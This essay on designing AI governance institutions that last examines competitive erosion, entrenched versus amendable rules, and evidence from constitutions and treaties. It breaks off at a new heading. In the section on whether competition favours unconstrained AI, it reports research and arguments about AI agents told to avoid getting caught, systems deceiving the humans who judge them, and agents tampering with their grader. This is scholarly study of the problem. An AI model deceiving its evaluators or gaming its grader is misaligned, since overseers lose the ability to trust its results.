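# How to design AI governance institutions that last

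## What it takes for an AI rule to outlast its makers

AI governance is the effort to control how companies, governments and individuals build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, treaties, technical standards and companies' promises about their own conduct. Nearly all of these are new, but some of the dangers they address have no obvious end date. If some kind of AI system is so dangerous that nobody should build it, it will probably still be dangerous after the officials and engineers who agreed on the ban have retired, and the computers needed to build it will probably cost much less by then. The ban will then have to work among people who did not write it and may not know what it was for.

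For an AI rule to outlast its makers, someone has to apply it to cases they did not foresee, amend it when it stops fitting, and act against those who break it. An *institution* here means a set of rules together with the bodies that do this work. Its *durability* is the continued operation of its rules over time. Technology threatens durability when it changes so much that legal definitions no longer cover it. So does a *power shift*, a change in the parties' relative strength after they have made an agreement. Breaking a rule also often brings an advantage, so rule-breakers may slowly come to dominate the field.

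### Competitive erosion

A safety rule usually costs money, for example by requiring months of extra testing or barring a company from selling a product. Firms and states that ignore the rule avoid these costs and can spend the money on more computers and staff, so they grow faster than those that follow it. The share of the world that follows the rule then shrinks, even if nobody repeals it. This is *competitive erosion*, the weakening of a rule because actors who do not bear its costs grow faster than those who do.

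If non-compliers start with a share *s* of all resources and their growth rate exceeds everyone else's by *g* a year, compounding continuously, they will match the compliers' resources after ln((1 − *s*)/*s*)/*g* years. For a group that starts with 1% of resources, the logarithm is about 4.6, so catching up takes about 230 years with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year and about 23 years with an advantage of 20.

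The time to parity depends on the non-compliers' starting share only through its logarithm, so reducing that share helps less than one might expect. If an intensive enforcement campaign cuts it from 1% of resources to 0.1%, parity is delayed by about 115 years when non-compliers have a 2% advantage, but by less than 12 years when they have a 20% advantage. Halving the advantage doubles the time to parity whatever the starting share. A regulator who must choose therefore has some reason to make evasion less profitable rather than hunt down the last few evaders.

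These figures hold only if the growth gap stays constant for generations and the compliers do nothing about it. In practice, the compliers might punish the non-compliers, which would slow or stop the process, or they might stop complying themselves. A company that sees its rivals pull ahead by 20% a year will probably reconsider its principles in less than 23 years.

### Does competition favour the least constrained AI?

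In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes the best-known argument that AI will turn this kind of erosion into a dominant force. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Developers build many different systems, they make new ones by copying and adapting old ones, and users adopt some far more widely than the rest.

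Hendrycks argues that such a process would favour AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with weak constraints. He imagines companies that give their agents a goal and some limits on how to pursue it. One company instructs its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has every option that the law-abiding agent has, plus a few more. It may seldom use them, but when breaking the law is profitable, it does better, its owner prospers and other companies copy it. After many rounds, most of the surviving agents have weak constraints. This can happen without anyone wanting it, including the agents, because "selfish" in this argument describes behaviour that helps a design spread at others' expense, whatever the intention. The effect builds up over generations, and a generation of AI systems can be very short,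 so it could happen quickly.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that the process has begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable and far harder to understand. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers gave up transparency when hardly anyone was paying for it or requiring it. It doesn't show what they would do if someone did.

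Critics have focused on that gap. The economist Tyler Cowen complained, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that the paper contains no formal model, and that any such model should include the obvious fact that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, develops the point at length. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding satisfies them, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed or refused to breed from the ones that bit. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and since companies have so far decided which AI systems to develop and release, AI is a domesticated species rather than a wild one.

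A competitive market does not change this by itself either. Boudry and Friederich observe that flying and nuclear power both became much safer while firms competed to sell them. Passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards, and courts made negligence expensive. For example, the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, and the settlements that followed, helped to bankrupt the airline Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, since it has many more uses and its workings are opaque. They also grant that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection could well produce the dangerous traits that Hendrycks describes.

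*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and infers from selection for usefulness that AI will be submissive rather than dominant. That inference is hasty, because people can select only for what they can see, and a system that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) supplies the kind of model Cowen asked for, in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If a system can gain resources by deceiving the human judges, in addition to those it gains through real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment, but AI systems may try to cheat on tests too. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, recount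 a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

A small experiment shows how much depends on what the selector rewards. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set populations of twenty AI agents to solve arithmetic problems for money. The agents differed only in their written instructions. Bankrupt agents dropped out and were replaced by agents with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that ignored wrong answers and charged for the length of the output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents knew nothing of the payment rules and received no feedback, so none of them could have been scheming. Arithmetic is a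 toy case, and the researchers chose it because they knew that longer working tends to give better answers. Still, the experiment gives some support to both camps, because selection produced what the selector paid for but sacrificed accuracy when the selector put no price on it.

Later exchanges have narrowed the dispute. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment does the selecting. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that even breeding can go wrong, because tests of outward behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked with the same limitation for millennia, and says that today's systems remain domesticated. Yet he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such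 a ban needs a boundary that officials can measure, and Rana and Singh point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators do not yet have one.

The domestication reply assumes that breeders will keep breeding carefully, year after year, even though it costs them money. In Lo and Zhao's model, that care tends to die out, because people who take the trouble to identify and support beneficial AI bear the whole burden while the benefits may go to everybody. Good behaviour that rests on restrictions also erodes once the restrictions end, unless some other reward sustains it. Real regulators face similar pressure. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. Boudry and Friederich may well be right about the present, but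 we can't infer much from that about 2100, because the selection will continue only if the institutions that do it last.

### What counts as lasting

Durability is different from *rigidity*, which is resistance to change. As Hendrycks notes, the US Federal Aviation Administration continually updates its rules to reflect lessons from accidents, and the system has kept working through all these revisions. A rule may stop working because it never changes. For example, a law that covers AI models above a fixed size would remain in force but no longer protect people if developers learned to build equally dangerous models below that size.

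*Effectiveness* is a separate concept, meaning the degree to which a rule achieves its purpose. Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. The testing rule was still operating, but it failed to keep the air clean. An institution can also survive only on paper, as when a legislature keeps a licensing law but stops paying the inspectors. By the definition used here, such an institution has ended, even if it still has a name and an address.

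Durability is not always good. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that very stable institutions might be necessary to preserve liberal democracy, but could also be catastrophic if their values were badly chosen and hard to revise.

### The arithmetic of survival

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an institution that exists at the start of a year ends during that year. National constitutions have a median lifespan of about 19 years. An institution with the same median and a constant hazard rate has about a 3.6% chance of ending each year and roughly a 2.6% chance of surviving a century.

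| Horizon | Chance of survival at 3.6% a year | Yearly hazard that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 33% | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 years | effectively zero | 0.07% |

An even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires an annual risk of failure about fifty times lower than that of the typical constitution. This assumes that the risk stays constant, which is a simplification. Fragile institutions fail early, so those that survive are sturdier on average, and the observed risk falls with age. AI might instead raise the risk by packing several technological upheavals into one lifetime.

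The threats to a rule also differ by time horizon. Over decades, it has to survive elections, recessions and new generations of technology, but some of its makers are still around to defend it. Over centuries, the makers are dead, the ranking of leading powers has probably changed, and even a 2% growth advantage for non-compliers has time to erode the rule. Beyond that, experience offers little guidance. Much of the discussion concerns *lock-in*, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, and Forethought's claim that institutions run by artificial general intelligence could last for millions of years. These timescales shrink if non-compliers have a large growth advantage. At 20% a year, erosion that would otherwise take centuries is complete within a single career.

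### Four requirements

To last, an AI rule needs protection from hasty change. A frightened or heavily lobbied government might repeal it in any given year, and even a small yearly chance of repeal becomes large over a century. The rule also needs a way to be amended, since its makers cannot foresee what AI will look like in thirty years. These needs conflict, because measures that stop lobbyists from weakening the rule may also stop engineers from making necessary corrections.

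*Enforcement that does not decay* is harder to secure than enforcement at the start, when memories are fresh and budgets are new. One reason, in Lo and Zhao's model, is that enforcers bear the burden of providing a benefit that others share. The remaining requirement is *resistance to takeover by stronger competitors*. Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AI systems, with human help, band together against any that try to seize power, and concedes that this works only while no single member is stronger than all the rest combined. A coalition of states faces the same limit. If the non-compliers act together, the coalition can no longer count on winning from roughly the time they match its strength.

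Researchers disagree about which of these requirements to put first. Some favour *entrenchment*, which makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule. Others want regular amendment, or agreements that lapse unless the parties renew them. A third group wants *self-enforcing* institutions, which each powerful party prefers to obey given what the others will do. A related approach is to build up groups that profit from a rule and will fight for it. Some propose handing enforcement to AI systems, while sceptics think nobody now alive knows enough to make permanent rules at all. These disagreements depend largely on questions that history can help answer: why some arms control and environmental treaties lasted, whether agreements survive when one party becomes much stronger, whether regulators keep to their purpose or come to serve the industry they oversee, and whether a legal definition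 of dangerous AI can keep up with the technology.

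## The case for rules that are hard to change

Suppose a government requires AI companies to stop training any model that fails a certain safety test. When the legislature passes this rule, no model has failed, so the cost of obeying it is hypothetical. A company first faces that cost when a model it has spent billions of dollars on fails the test. By then a rival may be close behind, and the company's executives will be telling ministers that the test is too strict. Legislators who supported the rule in calmer times may now vote for a one-time suspension.

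Advocates of entrenchment argue that people judge a safeguard better before it constrains them, so they should decide in advance and make the decision hard to undo. Constitutional theorists often compare this to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to follow the Sirens' song. Companies that expect a rule to last also have more reason to hire safety engineers instead of spending money on lobbyists, as they might if they expected the rule to disappear within a year.

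A country that elects a parliament every four years will have 25 of them in a century, and a rule that an ordinary majority can repeal has to survive all of them. If each parliament has a one-in-five chance of wanting repeal, independently of the others, the rule has a 0.4% chance of lasting the century. If repeal requires two successive parliaments to agree, the chance rises to 43%. The real gain is smaller, because a party that wins one election often wins the next, but even a modest obstacle to repeal can make a large difference over a long period.

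### Ways to make repeal harder

The most common device is a supermajority, a larger vote than ordinary laws need. Böckenförde (2017), in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, gives three-fifths and two-thirds as the usual thresholds and admits that these figures are somewhat arbitrary. The threshold should be high enough that a government normally can't reach it without some of the opposition. Drafters also have to specify whether the fraction is of votes cast or of all members. If 60 members of a 100-seat chamber vote for repeal, 20 vote against and 20 abstain, repeal has more than two-thirds of the votes cast but less than two-thirds of the members. A very high threshold can let a small group block a change that nearly everyone wants.

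Drafters can also require several bodies to agree to a change. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes current proposals for amendments as "dead on arrival", though some of them are presumably good ideas. Requiring agreement works best when the bodies answer to different people, because the extra votes don't constrain a party that controls them all.

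Another option is to make politicians wait for an election. In the Netherlands, parliament approves an amendment, voters elect a new parliament, and both houses must then approve it again by two-thirds. This gives people time to calm down, but it is slow. In Finland, a two-thirds majority must also wait for an election, but five-sixths of parliament can amend the constitution in a single session. A similar arrangement might suit AI rules, since a real emergency could persuade five-sixths of a parliament, but a lobbying campaign probably couldn't.

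The most extreme device is a clause that nobody may amend. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, bars amendments that affect the country's division into federal states, the states' part in making laws, or the basic principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Such clauses have become more common. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai 2017) reports that 17% of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944 had one, compared with 53% of those written between 1989 and 2013. In several countries, including India and Brazil, courts may strike down amendments that violate unamendable principles, which gives unelected judges the final decision. Böckenförde warns that if an unamendable rule becomes untenable, a country cannot correct it without breaking the whole constitutional settlement.

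### Repeal in two steps

These devices are much weaker if drafters forget to protect the amendment rule itself. Suppose Article 10 of a constitution bans some type of AI system and Article 11 prohibits amending Article 10, but nothing protects Article 11. A legislature with enough votes for an ordinary amendment can delete Article 11 and then delete Article 10.

Legislatures have removed rules that were meant to be hard to change. Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production an unamendable principle. As Roznai recounts, the Portuguese dropped it from the list of unamendable principles in 1989, and nobody asked the courts to review the change. In 1995, Hungary's parliament required a four-fifths vote to start drafting a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal this requirement. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats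 in 2010, removed the requirement and wrote a new constitution on its own. Scheppele (2016) points out that all of this was formally legal. According to *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, the old constitution had changed ten times within half a year before the new one appeared.

The remedy is to write a sentence that protects both the rule and itself from amendment. Suber, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, offers the model "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." Most drafters of unamendable clauses have not protected the clause itself. Article 79(3) does not list Article 79 among the things it protects, although German lawyers generally treat it as protected by implication. Roznai thinks courts everywhere should do the same, because he considers it a fraud on the constitution to repeal the protection first and then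 the rule. It seems safer to put the self-protection in the text than to rely on judges to infer it.

Roznai also argues that an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, because the people who pass it have no more authority than the people who may later want to change it. If so, most constitutions could not make AI safeguards unamendable, since they are older than the technology and any AI clause would be added by amendment. This limit has some merit, because it also applies to bad rules. In 1861 the US Congress proposed an amendment that would have forbidden it ever to abolish slavery.

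Hungary has since shown that a supermajority requirement stops protecting a law once the law's opponents win a supermajority. Fidesz passed several hundred "cardinal" laws that only a two-thirds majority can change, according to Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments", 2026). Fidesz then governed until 2026, so no opposing government tested these laws for about fifteen years. Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which succeeded it, has the two-thirds majority needed to change them. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026), and plans to make far fewer laws cardinal. It also wants an electoral system that makes a two-thirds majority unlikely for any party, as noviny.sk reports in *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť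 možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026). That might protect the constitution better than a higher threshold would, because a two-thirds requirement is a serious obstacle only where no single party can expect to meet it.

### Do hard-won agreements last longer?

The United States makes international agreements in two main ways. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement usually rests on simple majorities in both chambers of Congress, often through a law passed earlier, and sometimes on the president's authority alone. International law treats the two alike, so comparing them is a rough test of whether rules that are harder to adopt last longer.

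In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) followed 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which 5% were treaties. He counted an agreement as ended when the State Department dropped it from its annual list of agreements in force. He then used a survival model to compare how long treaties and executive agreements lasted, controlling for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the analysis. He estimates that a typical agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012 if it was an executive agreement and a 15% chance if it was a treaty.

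These two figures are probably a little too high. They look like cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over the whole period and so exceed the probability of a breakdown. Converting them into probabilities (1 − e^−0.5 and 1 − e^−0.15) gives 39% for executive agreements and 14% for treaties, and Nyarko's survival curves show almost the same numbers. The gap is still large, with hazard rates of about 1.7% a year for executive agreements and 0.5% for treaties. At those rates, 19% of the executive agreements and 61% of the treaties would survive a century.

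However, the comparison has a serious flaw. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not control for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are food-aid deals that governments replace every few years to adjust the quantities. The United States and Taiwan made four such deals between 1957 and 1967. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure, even though the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's own sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end. She thinks a planned end can make cooperation more reliable.

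Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, questions whether an agreement's age indicates its strength. The State Department's list gives no reasons for removals, so a broken agreement looks the same as one that both sides replaced with a better one. Nyarko's method also counts as survivors what Swaine calls "zombie pacts", agreements on the list that remain in force although they no longer matter to anyone.

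Another problem with using the study to defend entrenchment is that the two-thirds vote makes a treaty hard to enter, but presidents have generally been able to leave treaties without asking the Senate. If treaties do last longer, the likelier reason is that presidents seek Senate approval only for commitments that they and many senators care about. Nyarko reads the result similarly, comparing the treaty to a "pinky promise" that shows one is serious. The study therefore gives some support to seeking broad agreement at the start, but very little to making it hard to leave later.

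### Why the powerful obey

Even a perfectly drafted rule cannot enforce itself. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president or a large majority would obey a rule that stands in their way. Answering that courts will enforce it doesn't help much, because that leaves unexplained why people with armies obey judges, and sometimes they don't. When the Federalists lost power in the United States in 1801, they tried to keep control of the judiciary. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law that had created the new judgeships, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into compliance.

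Levinson collects several explanations from the social sciences for why people keep to existing rules. Rival groups may prefer a procedure they dislike to an endless fight over procedures. Parties that expect to lose power someday may spare the courts and agencies that will protect them when they do. Politicians and lobby groups spend years learning to work within the existing arrangements and don't want to start again. Some rules create or enrich groups that then defend them, and people eventually stop thinking of the rules as a choice. The legal scholar Chafetz replies that this list leaves out morality, since some people obey because they feel they ought to.

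Most of these forces take time to build up, so a new AI rule can't rely on them. The second may never develop. A party spares its rivals because it expects to need the same favour later, and a government or company that expects AI to give it a permanent lead won't expect to need it.

Levinson suspects that procedures are easier to entrench than particular policies. He imagines a university department so divided that its members could not agree on any single appointment. They may still defer to an appointments committee, because each faction expects to win some of the time. By the same logic, a regulator that decides many questions about AI may outlast a ban on one kind of system, since opponents of a ban lose every year. Levinson does not test this conjecture. A regulator with real discretion may also one day permit what its founders most wanted to prevent.

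### How easily AI rules come undone

Most current AI rules have no special protection against repeal, but they differ in how many people must agree to undo them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces several recent changes in the United States.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's leaders | Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the pledge in February 2025 |
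| Executive order | The president | President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Agency directive | The agency that issued it, or the White House | A 2024 memorandum gave people notice of federal AI use and a way to opt out, and its April 2025 replacement dropped both |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the executive's consent | Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 |

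Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it with a signature on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Changing a statute takes a legislative vote, but Colorado's legislature postponed its AI law and then replaced it before the main duties took effect, and the EU has postponed parts of its AI Act. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons had the weakest formal protection but lasted the longest, over six years. Google may have kept it because military work was not yet tempting enough, in which case the pledge failed when it was needed.

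The federal requirement that agencies keep inventories of the AI systems they use has done better, surviving two changes of president since it began in December 2020. It had stronger legal backing than the lost right to notice, because Congress wrote it into a statute in 2022. But the 2025 memorandum also kept human oversight and a way to appeal, which had no such backing, so legal backing can't be the whole explanation. Inventories are cheap and useful to the officials who keep them, and that may have protected them as much as the statute did.

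Three of the four rules in the table fell within about two years, which suggests that protection matters most at the beginning. Böckenförde notes that Cabo Verde and Timor-Leste require a larger majority for amendments during a constitution's first few years. Other countries could reasonably do the opposite and make early amendments easier, so that drafters can fix their mistakes. There is a case for both approaches with AI rules, because their opponents are organised from the start and their drafters have probably made mistakes.

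## The case for rules that can be amended and renewed

Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs, as Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) note in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. An AI law written today may look just as dated in fifty years. If officials have no lawful way to update it, they will probably replace it or quietly stop applying it. On this view, making a rule hard to change shortens its life. The statistical evidence for this argument is better than the evidence for entrenchment, but most of it concerns whole constitutions, and a constitution can survive while a particular rule disappears from it.

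### Constitutions as bargains

Elkins and colleagues see a constitution as a bargain among powerful groups, which lasts as long as keeping it suits them better than breaking it. Wars, economic crises and new technologies change what each group gets from the bargain, so the groups need a way to renegotiate. Elkins and colleagues call this view a theory of renegotiation in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), a chapter of their later book.

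The main threat, in their view, is a head of government who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can respect the limit, get round it lawfully by amending the constitution or persuading a court to reinterpret it, or suspend or replace the constitution. The choice depends on how likely other people are to resist and how hard the constitution is to amend. Leaders who expect resistance are more likely to respect the limit. When a leader is going to exceed the limit anyway, easy amendment helps because it lets them do so without destroying the rest of the constitution.

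Presidential term limits show how amendment can help a constitution survive. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and introduced one that suited him better. Decades later, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia pushed through amendments to remove similar limits, and their constitutions survived. Mexico's presidents have kept to a one-term limit for generations, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the prestige of the 1917 constitution.

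### How long constitutions last

To test the theory, the three researchers tried to record every constitution that an independent state adopted between 1789 and 2006, and found 792. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force. In a survival model that accounts for the unknown final lifespans of those 192, a constitution has a 19% chance of lasting 50 years.

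People cite several figures for the typical lifespan of a national constitution and tend to call them all averages. A 2006 draft of the paper gave a mean of 14.9 years and a median of eight, while the 2007 paper has a mean of 17 and a median of about 18. A 2007 university news article, *well constituted constitutions*, reported an average of 16. The best-known figure, 19, comes from the 2009 book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* and is a median, meaning that the model predicts half of all constitutions will last longer. One version of the publisher's description has "nine", which is almost certainly a misprint, because nineteen also appears in the book's *Conclusion*, along with the remark that Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire at that age.

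The 2007 mean is lower than the median, although a few very old constitutions should pull it up, most likely because the mean doesn't allow for the years that constitutions still in force have left. The median is the better guide, but it doesn't show the large differences between regions. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, calculates that constitutions have lasted an average of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, compared with 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

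In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, Elkins reports that the risk rises to a peak at about age fifteen and then declines, whereas the 2007 paper found peaks at about ten and thirty-five. Neither estimate suggests that an institution is safe once it has survived its first few years.

### Flexibility, inclusion and specificity

The researchers then estimated how features of a constitution and its surroundings affect its hazard rate, and they reported the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a constitution's risk of ending in a given year is twice what it would otherwise be, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half.

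| Feature or event | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Easiest amendment procedure, compared with the hardest | 0.05 |
| Longest text, compared with the shortest | 0.26 |
| Courts with the power of constitutional review | 0.57 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Coup | 2.21 |

*Flexibility*, or how easily people can adjust a constitution by amendment or through the courts, has the strongest support. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. These figures imply average hazard rates of about 0.7% and 4.1% a year. At those rates, 49% of the flexible constitutions and 1.7% of the rigid ones would last a century.

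*Inclusion* means that many citizens and groups take part in making the constitution, so that they know what is in it and may defend it. The evidence that inclusion helps constitutions last is weaker. Constitutions ratified by the public lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where referendums are a poor measure of what people want. Constitutions written during or soon after a foreign occupation did not end significantly sooner than others, although few of their citizens can have felt included.

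*Specificity* is the amount of detail in the text and the range of topics it covers. In 2007, Elkins and colleagues expected detailed constitutions to be replaced sooner, because they contain more commitments that could get in a leader's way. They found the opposite, and by 2009 they had made specificity part of their theory. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, argue that detail makes the rules clearer in a crisis and gives groups that were promised something a reason to defend the text. They also suggest that parties who can agree on details already trust each other. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known. If the last one is right, detail is mainly a sign of trust, and adding more of it to an AI law will not make the law last longer.

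### Norway and the United States

Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and only the United States has an older one. Ginsburg and Melton report that Norway had amended it 316 times by 2014, in 67 different years. Amendments let Jews enter the country in 1851, gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1913, and in 2012 ended a requirement that half of the cabinet be Lutheran. They also helped Norway change from a constitutional monarchy to a parliamentary democracy without replacing its constitution.

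But Norway's amendment procedure is not especially easy. Members of one parliament propose an amendment, voters elect the next parliament, and two-thirds of that parliament must approve it. The constitution also forbids amendments that contradict its principles. Supporters of entrenchment recommend all three of these devices, the supermajority, the intervening election and the protected core. Ginsburg and Melton call the procedure flexible because only two bodies have to agree, counting the two parliaments separately, while most countries require more. The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem to, and an AI rule with Norway's procedure might satisfy both.

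The US constitution does not fit the theory well. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) quotes Ginsburg and Melton's view that it fails on all three features: a small group who ignored their instructions wrote it, it contains little detail, and it is extremely hard to change. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122. A single exception like this does not refute a statistical tendency.

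The US constitution is hard to amend, but it may have lasted partly because judges do what amendments do elsewhere. The Supreme Court has filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century text to make it usable in a modern country. On this view, the constitution is flexible, but judges control most of the flexibility. This explanation makes it harder to test the theory that flexible constitutions last longer, because one can usually find some way in which a long-lived constitution has adapted. An AI treaty that was as hard to amend as the US constitution, and had no court to reinterpret it, would struggle to adapt.

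### Does easy amendment make constitutions last?

Stable countries may amend their constitutions more often, in which case frequent amendment is a result of stability and not a cause. To avoid this problem, Elkins and colleagues did not count amendments. They estimated how much each procedural requirement, such as the size of the majority, affects the chance of an amendment when other political conditions are the same, and then scored each constitution on its procedure alone. Other researchers, quoted in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, prefer to count actual amendments because political habits can matter more than the written procedure. That criticism is reasonable, but counting amendments again makes it hard to tell whether amendment causes stability or results from it.

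Scoring the procedure doesn't entirely remove the problem either, because countries don't get their procedures at random. Groups that trust each other may accept an easy procedure, while groups that don't may each insist on a veto. Trust also helps a constitution survive, so some of the model's estimated benefit from easy amendment may be due to trust. Geography and historical legacies could matter too. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, added them to the model because researchers knew little about their influence.

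Another difficulty is the definition of survival. Elkins and colleagues count a change as an amendment if politicians followed the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. South Korea has repeatedly overhauled its whole constitution by formal amendment. Where amendment is easy, a government can get a completely different constitution this way, and the old one counts as having survived. Some of the measured effect of easy amendment on survival could therefore come from the definition, but probably not most of it, because the typical amendment changes very little. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions have a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions, compared with 0.53 for replacements.

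Even a correlation of 0.98 is not very reassuring for AI rules, though. The Latin American presidents who removed their term limits also left most of the constitutional text unchanged. If the most important clause of an AI law bans a certain kind of system, a legislature can delete that clause and keep the licensing office and the reporting forms. The constitutional data give good reason to make an AI institution amendable, but they provide much less evidence about whether a particular prohibition will last longer if it is easy to amend.

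### Promises with an end date

Besides allowing amendment, international agreements often expire unless the parties renew them. Koremenos, who criticised Nyarko's comparison of treaties and executive agreements for ignoring planned endings, argues that this can make agreements more credible.

Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an event that turns an agreement from a benefit into a burden for one of its members. The chance that this happens is 92% within 50 years but only 23% within five. A government that promises to comply forever is promising something it will probably regret, and its partners know this. They have more reason to believe a five-year promise. If circumstances do change, the government can wait until the five years are up and ask for better terms, which may do it less harm than cheating or walking out.

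The argument applies when the future is uncertain, either because outside events may change who gains from the agreement or because nobody knows how it will work in practice. Both seem true of AI. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos found that governments use end dates more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more risk-averse, and less when end dates are burdensome.

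Koremenos's main evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004. Most have a planned end, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones, as she reports in *The Continent of International Law*. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she adds that 70% let members withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which excuses a member from some obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 of the 234 have none of these features. The clauses often carry conditions, such as a notice period, that make them harder to abuse.

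The sample shows what governments choose, but not whether cooperation lasts longer as a result. Koremenos infers that it does, partly by assuming that governments design agreements sensibly, which is not true of every government. There is better evidence that end dates help governments reach an agreement sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. This could matter for AI, where a year's delay is harmful, though renewals will take up some of the time saved.

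### Thirty years of coffee quotas

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price of coffee, and relied on importing countries to police the quotas. A country's quota also determined its voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2002) uses this case in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* to show how an agreement can cope with such changes.

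A permanent division of the market would have meant lasting defeat for one side or the other, so the negotiators gave the agreement a limited term. Governments changed the division in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil kept cooperating even though its share of the total quota fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

The quotas ended in 1989. Koremenos regards this as a success and compares it to a patient no longer going to hospital because a broken limb has healed. Latin American economies had diversified, and the United States, which had supported the agreement to keep its neighbours on its side in the Cold War, no longer needed it. This reading is rather generous, since almost any ending can be described as a recovery, and the quotas ended before the Cold War did. The comparison also fits AI poorly, because a treaty against a dangerous kind of AI has not succeeded if its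 members lose interest while the danger remains.

### Who may change an AI rule, and how often

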